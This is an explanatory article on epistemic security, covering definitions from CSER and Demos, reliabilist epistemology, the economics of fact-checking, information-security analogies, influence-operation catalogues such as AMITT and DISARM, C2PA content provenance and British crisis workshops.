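# Epistemic security: protecting the processes that give a society reliable beliefs

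## What epistemic security means

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge. Think tanks, defence scientists and researchers on catastrophic risk use the term to discuss how a country can have plenty of accurate information and still fail to act on it, because the information never reaches the people who need it or because those people no longer know whom to believe.

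In October 2020, Seger, Avin and colleagues' report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* defined a society as epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes that give it reliable beliefs. The report grew out of workshops on invented crises. Its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, has since used the term in policy work at the British think tank Demos.

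An epistemic threat is anything that makes the production, distribution, acquisition or assessment of information less reliable, whether or not anyone intends it. An adversary does this damage on purpose, and a blunderer does it by mistake. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, and it is also called disinformation when somebody spreads it deliberately.

### Four stages of a flood warning

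A flood warning can illustrate four stages: production, distribution, acquisition and assessment. In production, a gauge records the river's level every few minutes, and a forecaster at the flood agency uses the readings to predict that the river will top its banks at about four in the morning. In distribution, the agency sends text messages and local radio broadcasts the warning. A woman who lives by the river acquires the information when she reads the message on her phone, but her neighbour, whose phone is off, does not. In assessment, the woman decides whether the message is genuine and whether it applies to her street. She checks the agency's website, remembers that the last two warnings were right, and acts on this one.

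Each stage can fail through malice or by accident. Silt can block the gauge, or a saboteur can tamper with it. The agency may have let its contract with the phone company lapse. The message may get lost among forty other alerts. A prankster may have sent three fake warnings in the autumn, so that by winter the whole street ignores the real one. All of these failures end in a flooded kitchen, but each needs a different repair, and a better gauge doesn't help the neighbour whose phone is dead. A failure at one stage can also affect later stages. A reliable delivery system will still deliver a bad reading, and a run of false alarms in production impairs people's assessment of warnings months later.

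*Tackling misinformation during crisis*, which summarises the 2020 report by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists all four stages. CSER's shorter abstract leaves out acquisition. That stage is worth including because a correct, timely warning can still fail to reach the person it was meant for.

### Why the definition protects processes

The 2020 definition protects the way people arrive at beliefs, not a list of truths that everybody must accept. The clearest account of that process comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. Goldman didn't specify exactly what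 share of the beliefs a reliable process produces must be true, but it has to be well above half and need not be 100%.

The argument for looking at a belief's causes rests on cases like this one. Suppose Arthur has good grounds for believing two things, and a third follows logically from them. But he believes the third only because he hopes it is true, or because muddled reasoning happened to lead him to it. His belief is true but still unjustified, because the process that produced it usually produces falsehoods.

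A true belief reached by luck is insecure for the same reason. Suppose a household leaves home because a horoscope mentions water, on the one night of the year when the river rises. The family stays dry, but nobody should rely on the method next winter. Philosophers have described what is missing in several ways. Peter Unger required that the person not be right by accident. David Armstrong compared a good belief to a thermometer reading, which changes with the temperature. Later writers proposed a "safety" condition, under which someone knows something only if they would not believe it unless it were true.

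Goldman's theory concerns a single mind, but one of his refinements helps extend it to a society. He noted that inference is only conditionally reliable, meaning that it gives good conclusions when its premises are good. The same is true along the chain from gauge to household. The woman by the river may assess messages with great care, but her care produces true beliefs only if the forecaster's work was sound.

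Two standard objections to Goldman's theory are useful here, whether or not they succeed. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose faculty is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence that he possesses it. One day Norman comes to believe, through this faculty, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought the belief was unjustified even though the process was reliable. A household that obeys every text message is in Norman's position as long as all the messages happen to be genuine, because the habit works but nobody in the house would notice if it stopped working. In the other objection, a demon feeds everyone false perceptions that nobody could tell from true ones. Philosophers disagree about whether the victims' beliefs are justified. That dispute hardly matters for epistemic security, because either way the process has failed and the victims could not have done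 better by thinking harder.

A third objection, the generality problem, makes reliability harder to measure. One can describe the process behind any belief broadly ("reading a text message") or narrowly ("reading a text message from this agency, in winter, at night"), and each description has its own success rate. Anyone who estimates the reliability of "the news" as a percentage has chosen one description, and another could give a very different figure.

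If epistemic security depends on processes, a secure society will still contain false beliefs, because even reliable processes sometimes err. A government that spread only true statements but closed the laboratories and newspapers that could catch its errors would make its citizens less secure. Still, someone has to compare a process's results with the truth to learn whether it is reliable, so its defenders cannot stay neutral on every question of fact. The comparison is easy for flood warnings, because people can see whether the river rises. Nobody can yet check a claim about what a tax will do in ten years, so there is a greater risk that officials will call a process reliable because they like its conclusions.

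### Rival definitions

Seger has reworded the idea several times, and some of the changes alter its meaning. Her magazine article *Exploring epistemic security* (December 2022) described it as keeping knowledge safe, much as financial security keeps money safe, and included improving a society's capacity for knowledge as part of the task. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) defined it as the resilience of a society's "social epistemic systems" to interference, though the paper is mainly about how much epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises. Its examples of threats were influence operations by adversaries, the erosion of trust in expertise, and extreme polarisation, the last two of which can arise without anyone deliberately causing them.

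A society can be resilient to a threat without averting it. Suppose a town cannot stop fake flood warnings but corrects every one within ten minutes. It does rather well by the 2023 wording, on resilience, but fails by the 2020 wording, on averting threats, unless quick correction counts as a way of averting them. Two evaluators could therefore give the town opposite ratings if one counts false messages and the other times the corrections.

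Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) describes an information supply chain that should be healthy, robust and resilient to adverse influence. It identifies Britain's weak points as the mass digitisation of communication, the decline of news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation, and addresses its remedies to government. The supply chain model suits a ministry because people can inspect the links and take responsibility for them. It is less suited to describing how people assess information. Readers have to judge whether news is real, and they also produce news and pass it on, which buyers of ordinary goods don't usually do. Seger's more recent *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) again describes epistemic security as a collective ability to produce and exchange reliable and trustworthy information.

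The widest and most political definition comes from *Verification, deliberation, accountability* (Higgins and Martin, 2025), which ties epistemic security to the health of democracy. Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available evidence, and Natalie Martin is an academic. In their framework, a democracy needs people to be able to find out what is true, see that their voices matter, and hold power to account. Each of these three functions can be substantial, performative or simulated, and they call a country's movement between these conditions the "Arc of Democracy". Crises, bad actors and the incentives of digital platforms speed up democratic decline.

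The town by the river illustrates the difference. After a flood, residents ask for the gauge records, argue at a public meeting about where to build a wall, and vote out the councillor who ignored the forecasts. If the records are genuine and the meeting can change the plan, the functions are substantial. If the council holds the meeting after signing the contract, deliberation is a performance. If it invents the records and stages the meeting with its own supporters, only a simulation is left.

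Higgins and Martin can describe a failure that the four stages miss, in which accurate information reaches everybody, everybody judges it correctly, and nothing happens. Their remedy is just as broad, and a passage from their report, reproduced in Belshaw's *The Arc of Democracy*, lists eight tracks of action, from teaching critical thinking in primary school to building long-term alliances that support democratic resilience. The drawback is that a concept this broad takes in a good part of democratic theory. An authoritarian state might issue excellent flood warnings and still fail all three tests, and it seems more informative to say that it has reliable warnings and no accountability than to give it one low score for epistemic security. The four stages are more useful for locating a fault, and the three functions for judging whether finding it will make any difference.

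### Information integrity and calibrated trust

People often use "information integrity" for the same concern. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development, uses integrity to mean the quality of content and epistemic security to mean the stability of the system a society relies on for its knowledge. If every notice on a village's board is accurate, but only because one honest clerk writes them all, the village has high information integrity but poor epistemic security, because the notices may become unreliable when the clerk retires. The guide also warns that governments can misuse the language of security, and it recommends independent oversight and expiry dates for special powers.

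Stability is not enough, however, because people can be consistently wrong about whom to believe. They need calibrated trust, which is high where a source is trustworthy and low where it is not. Seger's 2022 article argues for this by describing two kinds of damage that deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) can do. They can fool people into believing something false. Their existence also gives people a reason to dismiss genuine recordings, and Seger notes that claims of fakery helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. A campaign that teaches the public to doubt everything would make people less likely to believe deepfakes but more likely to dismiss genuine recordings.

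For the same reason, more trust is not always an improvement. If the flood agency has become careless, residents ought to trust it less. A survey that finds a change in trust in an institution does not show whether assessment is getting better unless someone also measures how far the institution deserves that trust.

Calibration is hard for an individual, so most people use shortcuts. They lean towards what many others seem to believe, or what people close to them believe. Seger argues that these shortcuts work well enough day to day but are easy to exploit, because a few hundred automated accounts can make a belief look widely held. Somebody has to do the slower work of checking claims, and it is not obvious who will pay for it.

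### Why checking is short of money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not diminish it and it is hard to stop others from using it. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) puts useful knowledge in this class. The theory of relativity, for example, is hard to withhold and cannot be used up. A doughnut is not a public good, because it is easy to withhold and is gone once someone eats it. A journal subscription is also easy to withhold, so it doesn't qualify either, even though one person's reading takes nothing from another's. The philosopher Peter Levine, who contributed to the book, cites Thomas Jefferson's similar point that a person who receives an idea gains by it without lessening the giver's.

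This benefits readers but makes checking harder to sell. Suppose testing a rumour about the town's drinking water costs £2,000, and a sound answer is worth £1 to each of 10,000 residents. The town would gain a net £8,000, but no single resident will spend £2,000 for a benefit of £1, and each can hope that somebody else pays. Economists call this free riding. A newspaper has a similar problem, because it bears the whole cost of verifying a story and its rivals can repeat the finding within minutes. It also competes for attention, and the CSER summary describes the resulting trade-off between being truthful and catching the eye.

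Some organizations have good reason to check facts for themselves. A bank investigates a borrower before lending because it bears the loss if it judges wrongly and can keep what it learns to itself. The shortage of checking is worst where the benefits are spread thinly over many people, as with local news or the replication of experiments. A paywall raises money, but it reduces the public benefit by shutting some people out.

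Using knowledge does not deplete it, but keeping it reliable takes labour. Hess and Ostrom distinguish ideas from the artifacts that express them, such as books and databases, and from the facilities that store those artifacts, such as libraries and networks. Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies this to data in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that curating it, hosting it and maintaining its provenance (the record of where it came from and how it changed) compete for the same limited labour. For example, a million people can read the river level at once, but the technician who maintains the gauges can clean only one at a time.

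Organising people to share the cost runs into the same difficulty. Hess and Ostrom (2003) explain in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that a set of rules for a shared resource is itself a public good, since everyone in the group benefits from them whether or not they helped to write them. Monitoring whether people keep the rules is also a public good. So a town that founds a fact-checking service still needs someone to check the service, and few residents will volunteer.

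Underfunding is therefore likely but not inevitable. In her fieldwork, Ostrom found many communities that had looked after shared resources for generations, with clear boundaries, rules that members could change, monitoring, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. Hess and Ostrom caution that these findings come from small and fairly homogeneous groups, and they leave open whether the same principles work for something as large and varied as public knowledge.

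In the opinion article *Who sifts?*, Buse and Hawkes (2026) argue that the institutions that turn information into evidence for public health policy are losing both money and standing, just as generative AI floods them with fluent, unsourced writing. Tracing a plausible claim to its source still takes a person hours, though producing one now takes almost no effort.

Epistemic security resembles infrastructure in some ways. Seger (2026) argues in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that information functions as critical infrastructure during an emergency, because people need it to decide whether to evacuate, withdraw cash or stay put. Like a water network, the system that supplies this information serves many purposes its builders didn't plan for. It needs maintenance even in quiet years, when nobody notices it, and one break can cause failures far away. But the two differ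 in how they should be controlled. A single competent operator may be the best arrangement for a water network, and chemists agree on what counts as clean water. Public argument has no equivalent test, and a single operator would be dangerous because anyone who took it over would control everything that depends on it.

### An illustration with a jury

A theorem from 1785 makes that danger precise. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd sizes) and approaches certainty.

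Let 101 residents vote on whether the river will flood tonight, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are. Adding up the probabilities of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes gives

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.979

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. Individually mediocre judges make an excellent group. If all 101 copy the same resident, however, there is really only one judgement in the room, and the majority is right 60% of the time.

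Now suppose that an adversary corrupts one source, that 21 residents follow it, and that all 21 vote for the wrong answer. The other 80 remain independent and 60% accurate. A correct majority still takes 51 votes, and all of them must come from the 80:

Σ C(80, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(80 − k), for k from 51 to 80, ≈ 0.286

On average the 80 supply only 48 correct votes, three too few.

| Situation | Correct votes needed | Chance that the majority is right |
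|---|---|---|
| 101 independent residents | 51 of 101 | about 98% |
| All 101 copy one resident | that resident's vote | 60% |
| 21 stay at home, 80 vote independently | 41 of 80 | more than 95% |
| 21 follow a corrupted source, 80 vote independently | 51 of 80 | about 29% |

These hypothetical figures illustrate a mechanism. Losing 21 voters barely changes the group's accuracy. But if the same 21 all err together, the group's chance of being right falls from near certainty to well below half, even though the other four fifths of the residents judge as well as before.

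The collapse happens when the expected share of correct votes falls below one half. If a fraction f of a large group follows the corrupted source and everyone else is right with probability p, that share is (1 − f) × p, which stays above one half only while f is smaller than 1 − 1/(2p). With p at 60%, the limit is one sixth, or about 17 people in 101. With p at 80%, it is three eighths. Better individual judgement therefore lets the group tolerate more corruption, in addition to making each person right more often.

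The assumptions are strong, since real questions often have more than two answers, people differ in skill, and most beliefs never come to a vote. Independence is the least realistic of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and a secret ballot doesn't prevent this. Shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once. If it lowers each resident's accuracy to 40%, adding people makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible and defends only the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

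Following a common source is not always a weakness either. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that shared influences such as opinion leaders do not easily settle whether votes are independent. On the numbers above, residents who all copied a flood agency with a 99% record would be right more often than the 101 independent judges. They would be right to defer to the agency if they could tell when it had gone wrong, which requires some of them to have a way of checking the river that does not depend on it. Counting sources will not show whether they have one. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, warns that systems that look diverse can be secretly coupled, as five local papers are when they all print the same agency's copy.

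## How it differs from cybersecurity and information security

Much of the vocabulary of epistemic security, such as "threat", "adversary" and "resilience", comes from computer security. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and the data and services that depend on them. Information security protects information, whether digital or on paper. Information security practitioners have developed their methods over decades, and several groups have tried to apply them to public knowledge. Some of those methods transfer well, but others rely on someone having authority over what a society believes, and nobody has that authority.

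### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three standard aims. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, takes its definitions of them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see or disclose information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and it includes authenticity and non-repudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent a message). Availability means ensuring timely and reliable access to information.

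A flood agency's warning system can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability and still send out a falsehood. Suppose a forecaster expects the river to top its banks at 4 am but types "4 pm" by mistake. The system keeps the subscribers' phone numbers private, delivers the message exactly as he typed it, and reaches every phone within thirty seconds. It would pass an audit on all three properties, but the street would flood twelve hours before anyone expected it. The system would also pass if an adversary had bribed the forecaster to type the wrong time.

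A breach can also give the public accurate information. Before the US presidential election of 2016, hackers stole political e-mails and released them. The theft broke confidentiality, but voters who read a genuine e-mail learned something true. If the leak misled them, it was because the hackers published only one side's secrets.

Of the three properties, confidentiality applies least to epistemic security. Public knowledge is useful because people share it, and a council that hides the gauge records leaves residents less able to judge the next forecast. Secrecy can still help when hiding something about one person gives everyone else better information. A secret ballot lets people vote as they really think, and a witness may talk to a newspaper only if it conceals her name.

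Integrity also applies to the records a society relies on. Gauge logs, certified vote counts and laboratory notebooks should stay as they were written, and any change should leave a trace. But knowledge improves through modification, and revising predictions is part of a forecaster's job. The NIST definition of integrity covers only "improper" modification. Someone in a company has the authority to decide which changes are improper, but nobody has that authority in a dispute about what caused a flood, so people have to settle it by evidence and argument.

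Availability carries over best, because it corresponds closely to the distribution and acquisition of information. But a working website does not help much if nobody can pick out the message that matters. An adversary could send residents forty fake alerts without touching the flood agency's servers. A 2004 US federal standard, cited by the digital records project InterPARES Trust, defines a loss of availability as the disruption of access to information or of its *use*. By that definition, the fake alerts are an attack on availability even though every server is still running.

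Some practitioners prefer a list of six properties, which the glossary in Credibility Coalition's *Building standards for misinfosec* (2019) gives as confidentiality, possession, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. The list doesn't include truth or the reader's ability to judge what she receives. Information security therefore covers the middle of the route from gauge to household fairly well, but it offers little help in judging whether the forecast was right or whether the woman by the river should believe it.

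### Democracy as an information system

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier tried to extend computer security to those missing parts. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) treats a country's political life as an information system. Such a system has an attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary could do damage, and its defenders need a threat model, an account of who might attack and how. Farrell and Schneier argue that existing cybersecurity approaches dealt with deterrence between states or the integrity of individual systems, and so missed attacks on people's shared expectations.

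Common knowledge, in the strict sense, is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. The essay *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018) uses "common political knowledge" more loosely for what people in a society broadly agree on, such as who the rulers are and how elections work. Contested political knowledge covers what people disagree about, such as tax rules or the proper role of government in the economy.

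Democracies and autocracies need agreement on different things. In a democracy, people have to agree on how votes turn into governments, which parties exist and what each stands for. They can disagree about who should govern, and the country benefits when they do, because parties that might lose have to offer voters better proposals. An autocracy needs everybody to know who is in charge and that they will stay in charge. It benefits when nobody knows which other groups have support or might join forces.

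An example shows why an autocrat fears common knowledge in particular. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in a town want the governor gone, and that each would join a protest only if she expected at least 50 others to come. The governor makes everyone praise him in public, so each opponent thinks that only about ten people share her view, and all 80 stay at home. If the true figure then appears on a screen in the main square while the whole town is watching, all 80 can expect enough others to come, although nobody has changed her opinion of the governor. Telling each opponent the figure in private would work less well, because none of them could be sure that the others knew it too.

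Farrell and Schneier cite Tunisia before the Arab Spring as a real example. The government required public displays of support, which made it hard for citizens to know how many others hated it. But it did not pay attention to Facebook in time, and people used the site to tell one another what they thought of their rulers. Once an incident had sparked a protest, they also used it to organise mass demonstrations quickly.

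In the model, the same kind of campaign can stabilise an autocracy and destabilise a democracy. If somebody floods the governor's town with invented parties, fake supporters and contradictory rumours, the 80 opponents can no longer tell real allies from the governor's puppets, so they stay at home and he is safer. In a democratic town, the same flood makes the losing side doubt the vote count and doubt that its opponents are real people, so it may refuse to accept the result. Farrell and Schneier use this difference to explain why techniques that stabilise Russia destabilise the United States.

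Farrell and Schneier propose three defences. Democracies should strengthen public confidence in the institutions that maintain common political knowledge. They should make it harder for foreign groups to work with domestic ones, for instance through transparency in political funding. And they should treat attacks by insiders as no less dangerous than attacks by foreigners. The census shows how insiders can do harm. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier point out that minorities and undocumented immigrants are less likely to return their census forms, and that a proposed question about immigration status could make the undercount worse. A government could thus damage a basic public statistic without any hacking, by adding one question to a form.

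The evidence for the model consists of examples. Tunisia fits it well, but the essay does not measure whether any campaign changed how many Americans accepted an election result. When Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *Information Attacks against Democracies*, one reader objected that Americans already disagreed passionately about whether their presidents were legitimate. Another replied that Americans still accepted who the president was, and that this was why the country had no coup or shadow government.

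An election official who proves that her colleagues stuffed the ballot boxes turns common political knowledge into contested knowledge, just as a liar who invented the same story would. The model cannot distinguish the two cases without taking into account whether the accusation is true. Strengthening confidence in an institution is a good defence only if the institution deserves it, so the model needs to include calibrated trust as well as stability.

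### A catalogue of influence techniques

While Farrell and Schneier worked from political theory, another group started from the daily work of security teams. In December 2018, members of the Credibility Coalition, a network concerned with the quality of online information, set up a working group on "misinfosec", a blend of "misinformation" and "information security". The group modelled its work on ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. ATT&CK lists the steps an intruder takes, called tactics, such as gaining initial access. Under each tactic it lists techniques, such as e-mailing a malicious attachment to a chosen employee. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the part of the catalogue covering company systems now has 15 tactics and 227 techniques.

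The working group first tried and failed to fit misinformation into ATT&CK's own stages. It then documented more than 63 incidents and campaigns, mostly from 2012 to 2018, broke them down into over 145 techniques, and sorted those into twelve roughly chronological stages. It also separated what an attacker has to do from how they do it, which cut the number of techniques to 54. The resulting catalogue, AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques), is based on 22 of the incidents. It groups the stages into planning, preparation, execution and evaluation phases.

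One of the group's sample incidents shows how the phases work. On 11 September 2014, Twitter accounts falsely reported a powerful explosion at a chemical plant in Centerville, Louisiana. The group thought the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, was probably responsible. In AMITT, preparation includes making the messages, images and video and setting up the accounts. During execution, the fake accounts posted the messages and tagged journalists, news outlets and politicians so that someone with a large following might pass them on. They also repeated the messages to make the story look widespread.

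People debunked the hoax within a day, and it did not spread far. But the group presumed that the operators were testing their methods, and it linked the hoax to similar ones about Ebola in Atlanta and a phosphorus disaster. If they were, the evaluation phase mattered most to them, and a defender who only counted how many readers believed the story would have missed its purpose.

AMITT describes an attack from the attacker's side because a defender can disrupt stages that the public never sees. The idea comes from the military "kill chain", a sequence of steps that fails if any one of them is stopped. An attacker starts with an aim and then develops stories, accounts and posts to achieve it, but defenders usually see only the accounts and posts and have to work backwards from them. AMITT gives teams a shared catalogue of steps, so one team can tell another which step it has found.

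To exchange such reports, the group adapted STIX, a standard format for sharing information about hacking. The table shows some of the group's equivalents.

| In a STIX report on hacking | In a report on misinformation |
|---|---|
| Observed data | Messages, user accounts |
| Indicator | Posting rates, follow rates |
| Tool | Bot software, marketing tools |
| Malware | A malicious narrative, such as a story or meme |
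| Vulnerability | Cognitive biases, weaknesses in a community's structure |

After the working group's first report, MITRE and Florida International University extended AMITT into a version called SP!CE, and the two merged into DISARM in 2022, according to *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025). In 2023, researchers at Meta published their own kill chain, which has ten steps. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* lists the European Union, the United Nations and NATO among DISARM's users. The World Health Organization (WHO) used DISARM against anti-vaccination campaigns across Europe. Because every technique has a number, the WHO's teams could match what they saw in different languages without translating all of it.

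The most detailed recent use comes from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. EEAS (2026) used the STIX format to record 540 incidents of foreign manipulation during 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, though it saw signs that these were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. It also used DISARM's categories to describe Russia's aims, which were mostly to distort existing information and to divide societies.

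These figures reflect both what attackers did and where analysts looked. X accounted for 88% of the recorded content, partly because researchers can get data from it more easily than from other platforms. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025, but EEAS says much of the AI-generated material was poor and drew little genuine engagement. Governments can use incident counts to decide where to look, but the counts don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became less reliable.

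DISARM's list of defences has also lagged behind its list of attacks, as it has proved easier to describe influence campaigns than to agree on how anyone may respond to them. ATT&CK lists 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies for company systems. DISARM's corresponding list comes from a 2019 volunteer workshop and includes censorship because some governments respond that way. The DISARM Foundation advises caution in using this list and is developing an alternative based on democratic values.

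### Testing the analogy

After a ransomware attack, a hospital can wipe its machines and restore the previous night's backup, because everybody agrees that those files were the right ones. A country has no such backup of its beliefs, and few people would want to restore one, since some of those beliefs were wrong. The working group's table, which puts narratives in the place of malware, doesn't account for this difficulty. An analyst can identify malware by what the code does to a machine, but to decide whether a story is malicious, she has to find out whether it is false, or who is spreading it and why. A true story that a foreign intelligence service promotes is hard to classify at all.

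Ownership is different too. A company owns its network and can revoke access for anyone who misuses it, but nobody administers public debate as a whole. A social media platform can remove a rumour from its own site, but people can still spread it in private messages and in conversation.

A company can treat anyone on its network without permission as an intruder, whatever their motives, but in a democracy nearly everyone has permission to speak, and many of the people who spread an adversary's message are citizens who believe it. The EEAS defines foreign manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. The 2019 working group argued that a falsehood does the same harm whatever the intentions of those who pass it on. That may be right, but the remedy depends heavily on those intentions. A security team can disconnect an infected laptop without asking what its owner thinks, whereas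 a citizen who repeats a mistaken rumour is exercising a right.

Minds also cannot be patched like software. A company can write one patch that closes the same hole on a million machines, but people differ from one another, and the "vulnerabilities" in the table are often useful habits. The woman by the river learns that the bridge is closed because she believes her neighbours. If a training course taught her to stop believing them, she would resist rumours but also miss warnings.

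Security practitioners can fairly reply to some of this that they do not work with perfect states either. A competent team decides which losses would be worst, makes attacks more expensive and plans for recovery, without promising that there will be no intrusions. EEAS similarly concedes that it cannot entirely stop hostile states from manipulating information, and aims instead to raise their costs. Cybersecurity also depends on human behaviour, since the malicious attachment does nothing until an employee opens it. The Credibility Coalition group went further, arguing that most offensive hacking rests on misinformation because intruders want their targets to act on information that is hidden, altered or false. Nobody can patch the forecaster's mind, but the flood agency can require a second person to check every message before it goes out, which would probably have caught "4 pm".

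The reply answers the objections about perfection and human weakness, but not the problem of authority. Risk management still needs someone to decide what counts as a loss, and in public debate that is often what people disagree about. The methods therefore work best on things that have an owner and a correct state, such as accounts, servers and records. For example, European police did not have to judge anyone's opinions in 2025 when they arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts that criminals used to hide their identities.

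### Signing a photograph

Provenance, the record of a file's origin and later changes, is the part of information security that transfers best to epistemic security. The main standard for making that record verifiable comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that calls its records Content Credentials. Its designers preferred proven technology to new inventions, so the standard uses X.509 certificates (C2PA, 2025), the same type of digital identity document that browsers use to check that they have reached a bank's real website.

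Suppose a resident photographs water coming over the river wall with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. It writes a set of assertions, such as the time of capture and the hash, and lists them in a claim. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private one. In C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, and the manifests attached to a file make up its provenance record. If a newspaper crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that records the crop and refers to the camera's manifest.

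A reader's software then checks the file in roughly this order, following the validation steps in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification:

1. It finds the most recent manifest and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature with the public key, and checks whether it trusts the authority that issued the signer's certificate.
3. It checks the time-stamp, and whether the issuer has since revoked the certificate.
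4. It compares each assertion with the hash of it in the claim.
5. It repeats the checks on any earlier versions or other files that went into the picture.
6. It computes the hash of the picture again and compares it with the signed one.

If somebody has painted in a bigger wave since the last signature, the final comparison fails.

Every difficulty with the wider analogy is smaller here. The file has a correct state, the one the signer signed, and the signer controls the key. The standard does not stop anybody from publishing an unsigned picture. It gives readers evidence and is not meant to change how they think.

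Adoption has begun but is partial. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still photographs as they are taken, but as of December 2026 it does not support video. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that the British government was testing the technology on some of its own material. The Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026), reporting for ITmedia from a provenance conference in Tokyo, writes that the standard's purpose has been shifting. People had expected it to expose fakes, but now that AI can make realistic footage, broadcasters such as Ukraine's public one have more need to prove that their own footage is genuine. Kodera adds that Japanese television cannot yet carry the credentials in its broadcast signal.

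Some platforms also strip the record from files that users upload. According to the explanatory site imgkey, online registries can restore the link, but few services have adopted them. A missing credential therefore proves very little. Most genuine photographs do not have one, so a reader who took its absence as a sign of fakery would reject most of them.

Even a perfect record proves only where an image came from. The Creator Assertions draft *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the certificate usually identifies the maker of the camera or software, not the photographer, and describes an optional addition with which photographers can prove their own part in the work. Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake picture and obtain a valid signature. Sony has a partial defense, which checks that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject. But no camera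 can detect that the people in front of it are acting, or that a newspaper has printed a genuine photograph of the flood above a false story that the council opened the gates on purpose.

Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly conclude in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* that provenance improves transparency and accountability but leaves people to decide what to believe. It can even make a mistake seem more authoritative. If the flood agency signed all its messages, the mistaken one that said "4 pm" would pass every provenance check.

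### Cognitive security

Cognitive security is a term from defence and security work for protecting people's beliefs and decisions from manipulation. It overlaps with cybersecurity when an attacker uses a machine to mislead a person. The Credibility Coalition group cites Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges and allegedly hid their true condition from the operators, who then saw no reason to intervene. The attack damaged the integrity of data on a computer, and it succeeded because the operators believed that data.

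Researchers in this field use both catalogues. *Towards Proactive Defense Against Cyber Cognitive Attacks* (2025) describes attacks with ATT&CK for the technical steps and DISARM for the persuasive ones, such as making deepfakes. It also tries to apply the kind of forecasting that cybersecurity teams use, but only with simple models because its dataset is too small for advanced ones.

Epistemic security is broader than cognitive security because it also covers accidents, such as silt in the river gauge. The two fields can also have different criteria for success. The 2019 working group drew on military writing about psychological operations, which includes "defensive propaganda" meant to preserve a population's accepted ways of acting. The group reported studies suggesting that a long-term strategy of this kind works better than rebutting individual claims. Suppose a ministry used such propaganda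 to convince the town that its flood wall was sound, when engineers had found cracks in it. Residents might then dismiss every hostile rumour about the wall. An officer responsible for cognitive security could count that as a success, even though the town would be less epistemically secure.

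## A bank run started by rumour: the British crisis workshops

The 2020 report is based on workshops that used six invented crises. CSER ran them with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. The organisers invited professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response. They reasoned that weak points in a society's supply of information are hard to see in quiet times, and that even an imaginary crisis makes them easier to find.

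### Maps of imaginary disasters

The six scenarios were a global health crisis, an economic collapse, a state fake-news campaign, a character assassination, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each, the group identified the people and organisations involved and mapped how they affect one another. The map for the health crisis shows adversaries in red, groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, and the public and other affected groups in green. Yellow marks the places where somebody could intervene.

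The group also used red-teaming, which means working through a scenario as the adversary would. A red team trying to spoil a vaccination campaign might realise that it could send out the wrong clinic addresses instead of convincing people that the vaccine is dangerous. Defenders who had prepared only to rebut medical falsehoods would not be ready for that.

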